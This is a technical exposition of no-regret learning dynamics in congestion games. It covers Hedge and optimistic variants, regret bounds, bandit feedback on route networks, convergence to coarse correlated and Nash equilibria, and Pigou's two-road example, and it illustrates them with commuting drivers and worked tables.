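The obvious learning rule, taking whichever choice has the lowest total cost so far, can leave a driver with steadily growing regret. If both drivers on the two links follow it and start on link 1, they both move to link 2 the next day, then both move back. They share a link every day, for a total cost of $T$ each. If one driver had stayed on link 1, that driver would have had it alone half the time, for a total cost of $\tfrac34T$, so regret grows by a quarter per round. Hartline shows that every rule without randomisation has this weakness against some sequence of costs, because an opponent who can predict the choice can make it the worst one.

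Hedge replaces the sharp switch with a gradual one. Let $c_t(a)$ be the cost that choice $a$ had, or would have had, in round $t$, and let $C_t(a)$ be its total up to and including that round. With step size $\eta$, the probability of $a$ in the next round is

$$x_{t+1}(a) = \frac{e^{-\eta C_t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-\eta C_t(b)}}.$$

With $d$ choices and costs between 0 and 1, the regret bound follows from tracking the total weight $W_t = \sum_a e^{-\eta C_t(a)}$, which starts at $d$.

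1. In each round, the total weight shrinks by the factor $\sum_a x_t(a)e^{-\eta c_t(a)}$. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, puts this factor at no more than $e^{-\eta\langle x_t,c_t\rangle + \eta^2/8}$, where $\langle x_t,c_t\rangle$ is the player's expected cost in that round.
2. Multiplying over all rounds gives $W_T \le d\,e^{-\eta A_T + \eta^2T/8}$, where $A_T$ is the player's total expected cost.
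3. The total weight is at least the weight of any single choice $b$, so $W_T \ge e^{-\eta C_T(b)}$.

Taking logarithms and combining the last two steps,

$$A_T - C_T(b) \le \frac{\ln d}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term arises because a player starts without knowing which choice is best, and it grows as the step gets smaller, while the second arises from reacting to costs that may not recur and grows with the step. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln d/T}$ balances the two and gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln d}$. If the players don't know $T$, a step proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ gives a bound of the same order.

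The proof holds however the costs arise. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that no rule can beat the order $\sqrt{T\log d}$ against an opponent who knows the rule and sets the costs. The bound grows slowly with the number of choices, increasing by a factor of only 2.7 from 3 choices to 3,000. This slow growth matters on networks with too many routes to list.

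Journeys on the three commuting roads range from 10 to 50 minutes, so the bound is multiplied by 40. The error, measured on the mixed strategies, is at most 1.9 minutes after 250 mornings and 0.94 minutes after 1,000. Halving the bound takes four times as many mornings. Each driver must also find out every morning how long the journey would have taken on the other two roads.

### Three rounds on two links

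In the two-link example, a driver's cost is 1/2 when alone on a link and 1 when sharing it. Suppose the step size is 1, and driver 1 initially chooses link 1 with probability 0.6 and driver 2 with probability 0.5. A driver's expected cost on a link is 1/2 plus half the probability that the other driver is on it.

| Round | Probability of link 1: driver 1, driver 2 | Driver 1's cost on links 1, 2 | Driver 2's cost on links 1, 2 | Expected cost to each |
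| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.500 | 0.750, 0.750 | 0.800, 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.600, 0.475 | 0.738, 0.762 | 0.800, 0.700 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0.606, 0.450 | 0.725, 0.775 | 0.803, 0.697 | 0.745 |

In round 1, driver 1 is indifferent between the links because driver 2 is equally likely to take either. For driver 2, link 1 has a cost 0.1 higher than link 2, so Hedge multiplies driver 2's odds of taking link 1 by $e^{-0.1}$, which lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.475. Link 1 is then slightly better for driver 1, whose probability of taking it rises in round 3. From then on, each driver's shift increases the other's incentive to keep shifting, and they drift towards driver 1 taking link 1 and driver 2 taking link 2.

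After three rounds, each driver has a total expected cost of 2.242. Driver 1's total would have been 2.213 by always taking link 1, so driver 1's regret is 0.030. Driver 2's total would have been 2.097 by always taking link 2, so driver 2's regret is 0.145. The average of the three rounds' mixed strategies is therefore a CCE up to an error of 0.145/3, or about 0.048. With a much larger fixed step, the drivers could jump from link to link together instead of separating.

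### Any coarse correlated equilibrium can be the limit

The converse also holds. For any CCE of a finite game, there are no-regret rules, one for each player, whose joint play converges to it. Monnot and Piliouras prove this using the same device as in the toll game, where players follow a repeating schedule and switch to an ordinary no-regret rule if anyone departs from it.

If the equilibrium's probabilities are fractions with a common denominator $K$, the schedule is a list of $K$ joint choices in which each appears in proportion to its probability. For the dispatcher's scheme, in which everyone takes road C on 40 per cent of mornings, $K$ is 10. If the four crowded mornings come first, each driver's regret climbs to 40 minutes, then falls to −20 by the end of the cycle. It never exceeds 40 minutes in later cycles.

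A complete cycle can't add positive regret, because the target is a CCE. While everyone follows the list, regret comes only from the unfinished part of the current cycle, so it stays bounded. Monnot and Piliouras approximate irrational probabilities with fractions.

The same freedom allows much narrower outcomes. Monnot and Piliouras also built rules that keep average regret below any chosen $\varepsilon$ against arbitrary opponents, but lead to an approximate Nash equilibrium when everyone uses them. The players first try every joint choice, then signal their costs to one another through their choices and compute the equilibrium they will play. They then check how often the others make each choice over longer and longer blocks of rounds, and switch to a no-regret rule for a while if someone fails the check. The stages before play settles can take a number of rounds exponential in the size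 of the game, so the construction proves that such rules exist but is not meant as a model of commuting.

Together, the theorem and its converse mean that an upper limit on a player's average cost holds for all no-regret learners in the long run exactly when it holds for every CCE. For instance, none of the three drivers will average more than 20 minutes in the long run, whatever no-regret rules they use. But all three could crowd onto road C on half of all mornings or never, and a narrower forecast requires assuming something about the particular rules they use.

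### Why predicting the next cost helps

Hedge's $\sqrt T$ bound holds even when an adversary chooses the costs. Costs produced by other learners are usually more predictable. If those learners change their probabilities gradually, each round's costs will resemble the last round's. In the worked example, driver 2's costs were the same in rounds 1 and 2 and changed by only 0.003 in round 3.

Plain Hedge doesn't make full use of this regularity. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) cites a proof that two players who both use Hedge with the same fixed step size have no general guarantee that both regrets grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

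Suppose a player could forecast the next cost exactly and include it in Hedge's weights before choosing. Each round then multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-\eta\langle x_t,c_t\rangle}$, and the $\eta^2/8$ term disappears from the proof. Regret is at most $\ln d/\eta$ however long the game lasts. The $\eta T/8$ term in Hedge's bound therefore comes entirely from not knowing the next cost.

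Optimistic Hedge uses the latest cost as a forecast of the next, so it counts that cost twice:

$$x_{t+1}(a) \propto e^{-\eta\,(C_t(a) + c_t(a))}.$$

In the two-link example, driver 2 would reach a probability of 0.450 in round 2 instead of round 3. Driver 1 hasn't moved, so the forecast is exactly right and driver 2's expected cost in round 2 falls from 0.748 to 0.745.

A bad forecast still costs something. Optimistic rules satisfy an inequality of the form

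$$R_i(T) \le \alpha + \beta\sum_t \lVert c_i^t - c_i^{t-1}\rVert^2 - \gamma\sum_t \lVert x_i^{t+1} - x_i^t\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the rule and its step size. The first sum charges the player for forecasting errors. The second gives a credit for the player's own movement. In a fixed game, one player's costs change only when other players change their probabilities, so the movement that causes one player's forecasting errors also earns a credit for somebody else. With a small enough step, the credits cover the charges when we add up all the players' inequalities, and the sum of everyone's regrets stays below a constant.

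Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire introduced this inequality in 2015. It didn't immediately give a constant bound for each player, because one player's very negative regret can offset another's large positive regret in the sum, and the distance to equilibrium depends on the largest regret. They still improved on $\sqrt T$ for each player. Probabilities move by about $\eta$ per round, so the inequality's variation term adds up to order $\eta^3T$, and balancing it against $\ln d/\eta$ gives regret of order $T^{1/4}$. In 2021, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich replaced the power of $T$ with $\log^4T$ by showing that play under Optimistic Hedge is smoother than this calculation assumes. Farina and colleagues reached $\log T$ a year later with a different rule, but their bound is proportional to the number of choices.

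### Slowing down the winner

Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025) address very negative regret in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*. Their players use Optimistic Hedge with a fixed step size until they have done much better than any fixed choice would have. Each player's step size then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to their lead. In the extreme, the player ignores the past and picks among all choices with equal probability.

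Deliberately handicapping a successful player can help because the error of the joint distribution depends on the least successful player. If the sum of the players' regrets is bounded and none is far below zero, none can be far above it. The proof applies this idea to a modified regret that can't be negative.

With $n$ players and at most $d$ choices each, every player's regret is of order $n\log^2d\,\log T$, and the average of the mixed strategies is a CCE up to an error of order

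$$\frac{n\log^2 d\,\log T}{T}.$$

The bound assumes that payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the game doesn't change, and every player uses the rule. It also assumes that after each round, every player sees the exact expected payoff of each of their choices against the others' current probabilities. The regret against arbitrary opponents is still of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

In *Cautious Optimism*, Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025) extended this step-size control from Hedge to a broad family of learning rules and kept the $\log T$ rate. Different players may use different rules from the family.

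### Constant regret

In August 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) gave a regret bound that does not depend on $T$. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) independently proved a much smaller constant bound in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*. Both methods make forecasts by extrapolating from many past rounds, and the number of terms in the forecast grows with the number of players.

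Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, showed in September that the previous round is enough. Their rule guarantees

$$R_i(T) \le 96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln d) \quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } T,$$

so the average of the mixed strategies is a CCE up to $96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln d)/T$. The assumptions are a fixed finite game with payoffs between 0 and 1, simultaneous choices, exact expected payoffs for all of a player's choices after each round, and the same rule for everyone. The step is $\eta = 1/(32\sqrt n)$, so players need to know how many of them there are, but not $T$ or one another's payoffs.

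The proof makes the value of a forecast especially clear. Let $u_t(a)$ be the advantage of choice $a$ in round $t$, meaning the player's expected cost minus the cost of $a$. The advantages average to zero under the player's own probabilities, and regret is the largest total advantage of any choice. The rule gives each choice a positive weight $g_t(a)$ that rises with its total advantage, then adjusts the weight by the latest advantage:

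$$x_t(a) \propto g_t(a)\,\bigl(1 + 4\eta\,u_{t-1}(a)\bigr).$$

The weights $g_t(a)$ are the slopes of a function $\Psi$ of the total advantages. It concerns a single player and is unrelated to Rosenthal's potential. If $\Psi$ stays small, so does the player's regret. Since the advantages average to zero under $x_t$,

$$\sum_a g_t(a)u_t(a) = -4\eta\sum_a g_t(a)\,u_{t-1}(a)\,u_t(a).$$

The left side determines the first-order change in $\Psi$. Without the adjustment it would be zero, leaving only the second-order change, which can raise $\Psi$ a little every round. Those small increases are where a $\sqrt T$ bound comes from. If the latest advantages predict the next ones perfectly, the right side becomes $-4\eta\sum_a g_t(a)u_t(a)^2$, and this fall more than covers the second-order rise. For an imperfect forecast, the change in $\Psi$ is at most

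$$2\eta^2\sum_a g_t(a)\bigl(u_t(a)-u_{t-1}(a)\bigr)^2 - \eta^2\sum_a g_t(a)u_t(a)^2.$$

Only forecasting errors can raise $\Psi$. Those errors come from changes in the players' probabilities, and the negative term limits how much the probabilities change. With the chosen step, this limit keeps the total squared movement of all the players bounded, however many rounds they play. Soleymani and Piliouras measure movement in the square roots of the probabilities, which bounds the combined effect of many players more tightly than earlier measures and reduces the factor $n$ to $\sqrt n$.

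A player who also wants protection from arbitrary opponents can monitor $\Psi$ and reduce the step size if $\Psi$ exceeds the level the theory allows. This adds at most $21\sqrt{T(2+\ln d)}$ to the regret bound and has no effect when all players use the rule.

### How far plain Optimistic Hedge goes

These results left open whether Optimistic Hedge needed any modification. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) improved the algorithm's regret bound to order $\sqrt n\log d\log T$. Ha then proved that the algorithm has constant regret with a small enough fixed step size, but the proof doesn't show how large the constant is.

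Dagan and colleagues found in November that with two players, a step size proportional to $1/d$ keeps regret to order $d\log d$, but with three or more, some games force regret that is exponential in $nd$. In those games, unless the step size is exponentially small, at least one player's regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the rule does not achieve no-regret learning.

Rapid oscillation causes the problem. When a player's costs oscillate with frequency $\omega$, the forecast changes the growth rate of regret by an amount proportional to $\tfrac12 - \cos\omega$. The forecast therefore lowers regret when the period is longer than six rounds, because the last cost predicts the next one fairly well, and raises it when the period is shorter, because the forecast is out of step with the costs. Dagan and colleagues drive two players into a four-round cycle that raises a third player's regret.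 They proved this for finite games in general but not for congestion games, whose potential function might rule out such cycles.

In *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, Ha and Luo (2026) repaired the rule the same month by shrinking its step as a smoothed version of the player's regret moves away from zero in either direction. Regret is then at most $5120\sqrt n\ln d$, the same order as for Multiplicative Optimism.

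| Rule | Year | Order of each player's regret when all use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge | 1997 | $\sqrt{T\log d}$ |
| Optimistic methods | 2015 | $\sqrt n\log d\;T^{1/4}$ |
| Optimistic Hedge | 2021 | $n\log d\log^4T$ |
| Farina and colleagues' rule | 2022 | $nd\log T$ |
| Cautious Optimism | 2025 | $n\log^2d\log T$ |
| *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* | 2026 | $n^{21}\log^4d$ |
| Abbadi and colleagues | 2026 | $n^3\log^2d$ |
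| Multiplicative Optimism | 2026 | $\sqrt n\log d$ |
| Optimistic Hedge with cautious steps | 2026 | $\sqrt n\log d$ |

Some dependence on the number of choices is unavoidable. Tsuchiya proved that for any pair of learning rules that set their probabilities deterministically, there is a two-player zero-sum game with $d$ choices per player in which at least one player's regret reaches at least $\tfrac1{24}\log_2d$.

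### What the fast rates mean for drivers

The constants matter over any realistic period. For three drivers and three roads, with costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound for Multiplicative Optimism is about 515. Hedge's bound of $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln 3}$ stays below that for the first 480,000 rounds, or some 1,300 years of daily driving, so the newer rule's proven advantage comes too late to matter to a commuter. In practice, the newer rule may do far better than its bound guarantees.

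The requirement for exact expected costs is a more basic obstacle, because drivers see only the actual traffic, not the probabilities behind it. If the other driver on the two links tosses a fair coin each day, link 1 costs 1/2 or 1 at random, and yesterday's cost doesn't help predict today's. The first driver's regret, measured on realised choices, then averages about $0.2\sqrt T$ whatever rule that driver uses.

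## Learning over many routes from limited information

The learning rules described so far keep a weight for every choice and use the cost of every choice after each round. In a city, the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of roads, so the list of weights soon becomes too long to store. A driver also sees the traffic only on the route they took. The storage problem can be solved without increasing regret. The limited feedback makes learning slower, and the known guaranteed convergence rates are much slower for a Nash equilibrium than for a CCE.

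### Hedge on edges

Call each road segment an edge and each point where segments meet a node. Hedge's weight for a route is the exponential of a sum over its edges, which is a product. If $C_t(e)$ is the total cost of edge $e$ up to round $t$, the weight of route $r$ is

$$e^{-\eta\sum_{e\in r}C_t(e)} = \prod_{e\in r} w(e), \qquad w(e) = e^{-\eta C_t(e)}.$$

So a driver needs to store only one number per edge, but must draw a route with probability proportional to its weight without listing all the routes.

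This is easiest when the network is a chain of $k$ stages and each stage offers two parallel edges, upper and lower. There are $2^k$ routes but only $2k$ edge weights. The total weight of all routes is

$$\prod_{j=1}^k \bigl(w(\text{upper}_j) + w(\text{lower}_j)\bigr),$$

because multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route. The driver can therefore choose separately at each stage, taking each edge with probability proportional to its weight.

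For example, suppose there are two stages and the step size is 0.1. The upper and lower edges have total delays so far of 30 and 40 minutes at the first stage, and 50 and 45 minutes at the second. The driver takes the upper edge with probability 0.731 at the first stage and 0.378 at the second, so the probability of taking both upper edges is 0.276. Running Hedge on the four complete routes, whose totals are 80, 75, 90 and 85 minutes, gives the same probability. With 18 stages, there are 262,144 routes but only 36 edge weights. With 50, there are more than a quadrillion routes and 100 edge weights.

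Regret also stays small. Each stage of the chain is a separate two-choice problem, and the regret for the journey is the sum of the regrets at each stage. If every edge costs between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret bound for a journey of $k$ stages is $k\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln2}$. For 18 stages and 1,000 rounds, that is about 0.34 per round on a journey that can cost up to 18.

Most networks don't split into independent stages, because an early turn determines which later turns are possible. György, Linder and colleagues (2007), in *The on-line shortest path problem under partial monitoring*, deal with any acyclic network, meaning one in which no route can return to a node it has left. They use dynamic programming, following earlier work by Takimoto and Warmuth. Let $Z(v)$ be the total weight of all routes from node $v$ to the destination. Set $Z$ to 1 at the destination and work backwards:

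$$Z(v) = \sum_{e:\,v\to u} w(e)\,Z(u).$$

The calculation uses each edge once. The driver then starts at the origin and, at each node $v$, takes edge $e$ to node $u$ with probability $w(e)Z(u)/Z(v)$. Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels the intermediate values of $Z$ and leaves the route's weight divided by the total weight of all routes. A second pass, forwards from the origin, gives the probability $q_e$ that the chosen route includes edge $e$.

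The method extends beyond roads to any game in which a player can quickly add up the weights of all their choices. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to players who each choose a spanning tree, a set of links that connects every node of a network without forming a loop. A classical theorem gives the total weight of all the trees as the determinant of a matrix, which a computer can calculate without listing the trees.

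### Three kinds of feedback

Suppose a driver's route crosses a bridge, follows a ring road and ends on a high street, and the three take 12, 7 and 20 minutes. Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, distinguish three amounts of information the driver might receive:

- Under full-information feedback, the driver learns the cost of every edge in the network, including those on other routes.
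- Under semi-bandit feedback, the driver learns the three separate times of 12, 7 and 20 minutes.
- Under bandit feedback, the driver learns only the total, 39 minutes.

The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays.

With semi-bandit feedback, the driver can replace each edge's cost $c_e$ by an estimate:

$$\hat c_e = \begin{cases} c_e/q_e & \text{if the route includes } e,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

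The estimate is right on average, since $q_e \cdot c_e/q_e = c_e$. If an edge costs 0.6 and the driver takes it one day in ten, the driver records 6 on that day and 0 on the other nine.

The estimate $\hat c_e$ is noisy when $q_e$ is small, because the average of $\hat c_e^2$ is $c_e^2/q_e$, which grows without limit as $q_e$ approaches zero. One observation of a rarely used edge can add so much to its estimated cost that the driver hardly ever tries it again, even if it has since become the best edge. If $q_e$ is zero, the driver learns nothing about the edge.

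So the driver has to explore. György and colleagues pick a small set of routes that together cover every edge, and make the driver take one of them at random on a fixed share of days. This limits the noise in the estimates, but the driver may spend those days on bad routes. The driver can instead divide by $q_e+\gamma$ rather than $q_e$, for a small positive $\gamma$. This underestimates the cost of rarely used edges, so the driver tries them a little more often, and no estimate can exceed $c_e/\gamma$.

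### CongestEXP

The standard bandit version of Hedge, EXP3, estimates a cost for each complete route. On an 18-stage chain, a driver who finds the first upper edge jammed updates the estimate for only one route, although 131,071 others use the same edge. EXP3's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of routes, while Hedge's full-information bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

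Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Taming the Exponential Action Set*, estimate costs edge by edge instead. Their rule, CongestEXP, runs Hedge on the edge weights with semi-bandit estimates in place of the true costs:

$$w(e) = e^{-\eta\sum_{s\le t}\hat c_e^s}, \qquad \Pr(r) \propto \prod_{e\in r}w(e).$$

There is no forced exploration. In the proof of Hedge's regret bound, noise enters through the average squared cost of a route under the driver's own probabilities. If every route has $k$ edges, this is at most

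$$k\sum_e q_e\,\hat c_e^2.$$

Since $\hat c_e^2$ has mean $c_e^2/q_e$, the factor $q_e$ cancels. An edge the driver seldom takes has a very noisy estimate but seldom affects the driver's costs. With $m$ edges whose costs lie between 0 and 1, the sum has mean at most $km$. The same calculation with one estimate per route gives a bound of $k^2$ times the number of routes. With a step size of $1/\sqrt T$, CongestEXP's regret is of order $km\sqrt T$.

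If every player uses the rule, average regret vanishes, so play approaches a CCE. But the cancellation holds on average over the random draws, so this shows only that the distribution of play, averaged over all possible histories, is close to a CCE. Kontogiannis and colleagues stress that a guarantee for the history that actually occurs needs a stronger regret bound that holds with high probability even when the other players react to the draws.

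Dong and colleagues also proved that CongestEXP converges very quickly to a Nash equilibrium, but only if the players have full information and start near a strict equilibrium, where any player who switched would do strictly worse. They left open whether it converges to Nash with semi-bandit feedback.

### A gradient method that also approaches Nash equilibrium

*Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (2022) had already given a rule that approaches a Nash equilibrium at a rate that does not depend on the number of routes. But the rule did not protect a player against regret if the others didn't follow it, so a selfish player had little reason to use it. The paper also raised the question of whether one rule could provide both guarantees.

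Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023), in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, found one. Each player keeps the probabilities $x_e$ of using each edge, instead of weights, and updates them by gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{t+1}\bigl[x^t - \gamma_t\,\hat c^t\bigr].$$

The player subtracts a multiple of the estimated costs, then $\Pi_{t+1}$ moves the result to the nearest valid list of probabilities in which every usable edge has probability at least $\mu_{t+1}$. The step size $\gamma_t$ falls as $t^{-3/5}$ and the minimum probability $\mu_t$ as $t^{-1/5}$, so exploration decreases slowly.

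The player then has to turn edge probabilities into routes. On a chain of two stages, suppose the player should take the upper edge with probability 0.7 at the first stage and 0.6 at the second. The smallest edge probability is 0.3, for the lower edge at the first stage. The player gives probability 0.3 to a route through that edge, such as lower-upper, and subtracts 0.3 from both edges on the route. Another 0.3 goes to upper-upper, and the last 0.4 to upper-lower. Each step uses up at least one edge, so the player never needs more than $m$ routes here. The choices at the two stages are now correlated, but this doesn't affect the player's expected cost, which depends only on the probability of using each edge.

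A player's regret is of order $m^2T^{4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, however the other players behave. Part of this comes from the exploration floor, because exploring at a rate of $t^{-1/5}$ adds up to order $T^{4/5}$ over $T$ rounds. Lowering the floor faster and taking smaller steps reduce the power of $T$ to 3/4, but they slow the approach to Nash equilibrium.

That approach depends on Rosenthal's potential, averaged over the players' independent draws. When one player changes their probabilities, this average changes by the same amount as that player's expected cost, just as the potential does after a single switch. So $\hat c_e$ is an unbiased estimate of the average's slope. When all players use the rule, their updates amount to noisy gradient descent on this average. The steps become small once no player can lower it much by changing their own probabilities, which means that no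 player can reduce their expected cost much by switching.

Panageas and colleagues proved that after about $n^{6.5}m^7/\varepsilon^5$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of players, the most any player could save by switching is, on average over the rounds, no more than $\varepsilon$. If the players don't know $n$ and $m$, the bound is $n^{7.5}m^{12.5}/\varepsilon^5$ rounds. The guarantee covers most rounds, but not necessarily the latest one.

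This is stronger than vanishing regret. Let $g_t(b)$ be the expected saving from playing $b$ in round $t$ instead of following the rule. Then

$$\max_b\sum_t g_t(b) \;\le\; \sum_t\max_b g_t(b).$$

The left side is regret, which allows a single alternative for the whole history. The right side allows a different alternative in each round, and the Nash guarantee keeps the average of this quantity small for every player. In the toll game, the scheduled drivers have vanishing regret, but each could save the toll in every round, so they never get closer to a Nash equilibrium.

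The proven rate is extremely slow. For two drivers on an 18-stage chain, with edge costs between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the Nash bound is about $7\times10^{17}$ rounds before constant factors, while CongestEXP's regret bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 40 million rounds. In experiments with two drivers on a chain of 19 nodes, Panageas and colleagues found that the possible savings shrank roughly as $t^{-1/2}$ over a million rounds, much faster than the $t^{-1/5}$ they had proved. The worst-case bound may therefore be a poor guide to convergence speed on typical networks.

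### When the driver knows only the total

Dadi and colleagues extended the gradient method to bandit feedback, where a player sees only the total cost of the route they took. Route totals don't always determine the cost of each edge. On the chain, for example, adding a minute to both edges of one stage and removing a minute from both edges of another leaves every route's total unchanged. But a player needs only the totals to choose a route.

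Write a route as a list $p$ of zeros and ones, with a one for each edge it includes, and let $\ell$ be its observed total cost. The estimate is

$$\hat c = \ell\,M^+p, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[pp^{\mathsf T}],$$

where $M$ records how often each pair of edges appears together under the player's current probabilities, and $M^+$ is its pseudoinverse, which reverses $M$ as far as possible. The estimated costs add up to the right total, on average, for every route.

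This requires the player to explore enough different combinations of edges, and visiting every edge may not be enough. Dadi and colleagues use a barycentric spanner, a small set of routes from which the player can build any other route as a linear combination with coefficients between −1 and 1. On a chain of $k$ stages, $k+1$ routes suffice. Route $j$, for $j = 0,1,\dots,k$, uses the lower edge for the first $j$ stages and the upper edge afterwards. The route that uses the lower edge only at stage 2 is route 0 minus route 1 plus route 2, and the same combination of their costs gives its cost. Small coefficients keep errors from growing when the player combines observations.

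The player reserves a probability of order $t^{-1/5}$ for these spanner routes and otherwise follows gradient descent. Regret is of order $m^{5.5}T^{4/5}$, and about $n^{13}m^{13}/\varepsilon^5$ rounds are enough for the average Nash guarantee. These powers come from the formal theorems. The paper's summary table instead lists $m^{2.8}$ for regret and $n^{13.5}$ for the Nash bound. On acyclic networks, each round takes polynomial time. Cevher, Dadi and colleagues later published this work and CongestEXP together in *Convergence to Equilibrium of No-regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*.

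The following table gives the position by 2024, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. EXP3's entry allows for the largest possible number of routes.

| Rule | Feedback | Regret, whatever the others do | Rounds to approach Nash if all use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXP3 on routes | bandit | $\sqrt{2^mT}$ | no guarantee |
| CongestEXP | semi-bandit | $km\sqrt T$ | no guarantee |
| Panageas and colleagues' gradient method | semi-bandit | $m^2T^{4/5}$ | $n^{6.5}m^7/\varepsilon^5$ |
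| Dadi and colleagues' gradient method | bandit | $m^{5.5}T^{4/5}$ | $n^{13}m^{13}/\varepsilon^5$ |

All four rules lead to CCE when everyone uses them. Only the gradient methods have a proven route to Nash equilibrium from limited feedback.

### Faster learning in 2025 and 2026

Later work improved the two guarantees separately. For CCE with bandit feedback, *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Maiti, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reduced regret to order $\sqrt{mT\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of routes and route costs lie between −1 and 1. The bound holds with high probability against opponents who react to the player. The paper also proved that no rule can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

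Their estimator avoids the matrix $M$. The driver chooses one edge at a time, with probabilities that depend only on the current node. The average total cost of journeys that use a given edge is the average cost of reaching the edge, plus the cost of the edge itself, plus the average cost of finishing the journey. If we add these averages over the edges of a route and subtract the average total cost of journeys through each intermediate node, the costs of reaching and leaving the nodes cancel, and only the route's own cost remains. The full rule estimates these averages from observed totals and adds a small number to each denominator to encourage exploration.

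Kontogiannis and colleagues point out that this method needs heavy computation every round. Their own rules use Hedge on edges, with regret of order $k\sqrt{mT}$ under semi-bandit feedback and $m^{2/3}k^{4/3}T^{2/3}$ under bandit feedback, where $k$ is now the number of edges on the longest route. Both bounds hold with high probability, so they apply to the empirical distribution of a single history of play. The semi-bandit bound is smaller than CongestEXP's by a factor of $\sqrt m$.

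Progress on Nash equilibrium has required more assumptions. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) assumes that all players have the same routes available and that edge costs rise strictly with load. Each player knows how many players there are and sees the loads and costs of the edges they use. The expected saving from switching then falls as $t^{-1/3}$, so bringing it below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds that grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^5$. The guarantee also applies to the current round. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) treats the harder case in which road conditions change over time. Its players see only their total costs, and its rates are slower.

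Michou and colleagues speed up learning by adding a penalty to the potential for differences between players' probabilities. The potential has many local minima when players can split up in different ways, but a large enough penalty leaves only one, at the equilibrium where everyone randomises identically. Players can estimate the average probabilities from the loads they see, so they don't need to share their own.

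That equilibrium can be poor. In the earlier two-link example, the penalty leads both drivers to toss fair coins, at an expected cost of 0.75 each. If they settled on different links, each driver's cost would be 0.5.

The penalty also removes the guarantee of low regret against opponents who don't use the same rule. Suppose the delay on each of two links equals the number of drivers on it, and the other driver always takes link A. The learner would face a delay of 2 on link A and 1 on link B, but the penalty pulls it towards the other driver's choice. If the penalty has strength 2, the learner ends up on link A half the time, and its regret grows by about 0.5 per round. The rule is therefore not a no-regret rule, although regret is only of order $T^{2/3}$ when everyone uses it. Michou and colleagues suggest that players could monitor their regret and drop the penalty if it grows too large.

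## Why coarse correlation adds nothing when players are infinitesimal

In a nonatomic congestion game, where no single driver affects the traffic, every coarse correlated equilibrium is a random choice among Wardrop equilibria. Any no-regret learning rules therefore lead to Wardrop equilibrium. With only a few drivers, by contrast, vanishing regret rules out very few outcomes, and few learning rules are guaranteed to approach Nash equilibrium.

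In the coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium of Koessler and colleagues, a mediator draws a flow $y$ at random, and obeying costs each population no more, on average, than always making any one fixed choice $b$. With $\mathbb E$ for the average over the draws, the condition for population $k$ is

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_a y^k_a\,c^k_a(y)\Bigr] \le \gamma^k\,\mathbb E\bigl[c^k_b(y)\bigr].$$

### Pigou's two roads

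In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, one unit of traffic chooses between two roads. The fixed road costs 1 however many drivers use it, and the variable road costs $x$ when a share $x$ of the traffic is on it. In the only Wardrop equilibrium, everyone takes the variable road, because it costs less than 1 whenever anyone is on the fixed road.

Suppose a mediator varies the traffic from day to day, and let $X$ be the random share on the variable road. On any given day, a share $1-X$ of the drivers pay 1 and the other $X$ pay $X$, so obeying costs $1-\mathbb E[X]+\mathbb E[X^2]$ on average. Always taking the variable road costs $\mathbb E[X]$. The coarse condition therefore requires

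$$1-\mathbb E[X]+\mathbb E[X^2]\le\mathbb E[X], \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb E\bigl[(1-X)^2\bigr]\le 0.$$

A square is never negative, so $X$ must equal 1 with probability 1. The mediator has no freedom at all.

Randomness doesn't help the mediator because obedient drivers are more likely to be sent to the variable road on days when many others are sent there too. Averaged over all trips on that road, its cost is $\mathbb E[X^2]/\mathbb E[X]$. Whenever $X$ varies, this exceeds $\mathbb E[X]$, the average cost for a driver who takes the road every day.

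The same calculation applies to learning. Over a run of days, always taking the variable road is the best fixed choice in hindsight, because its travel time never exceeds 1. Regret per day, averaged over the drivers, is therefore the average of $(1-X)^2$ over those days. If this regret is at most $e$, so is the mean squared gap between $X$ and its equilibrium value of 1.

| Share on the variable road | Average cost | Cost of always taking it | Average regret |
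| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 every day | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 every day | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1, by coin toss | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
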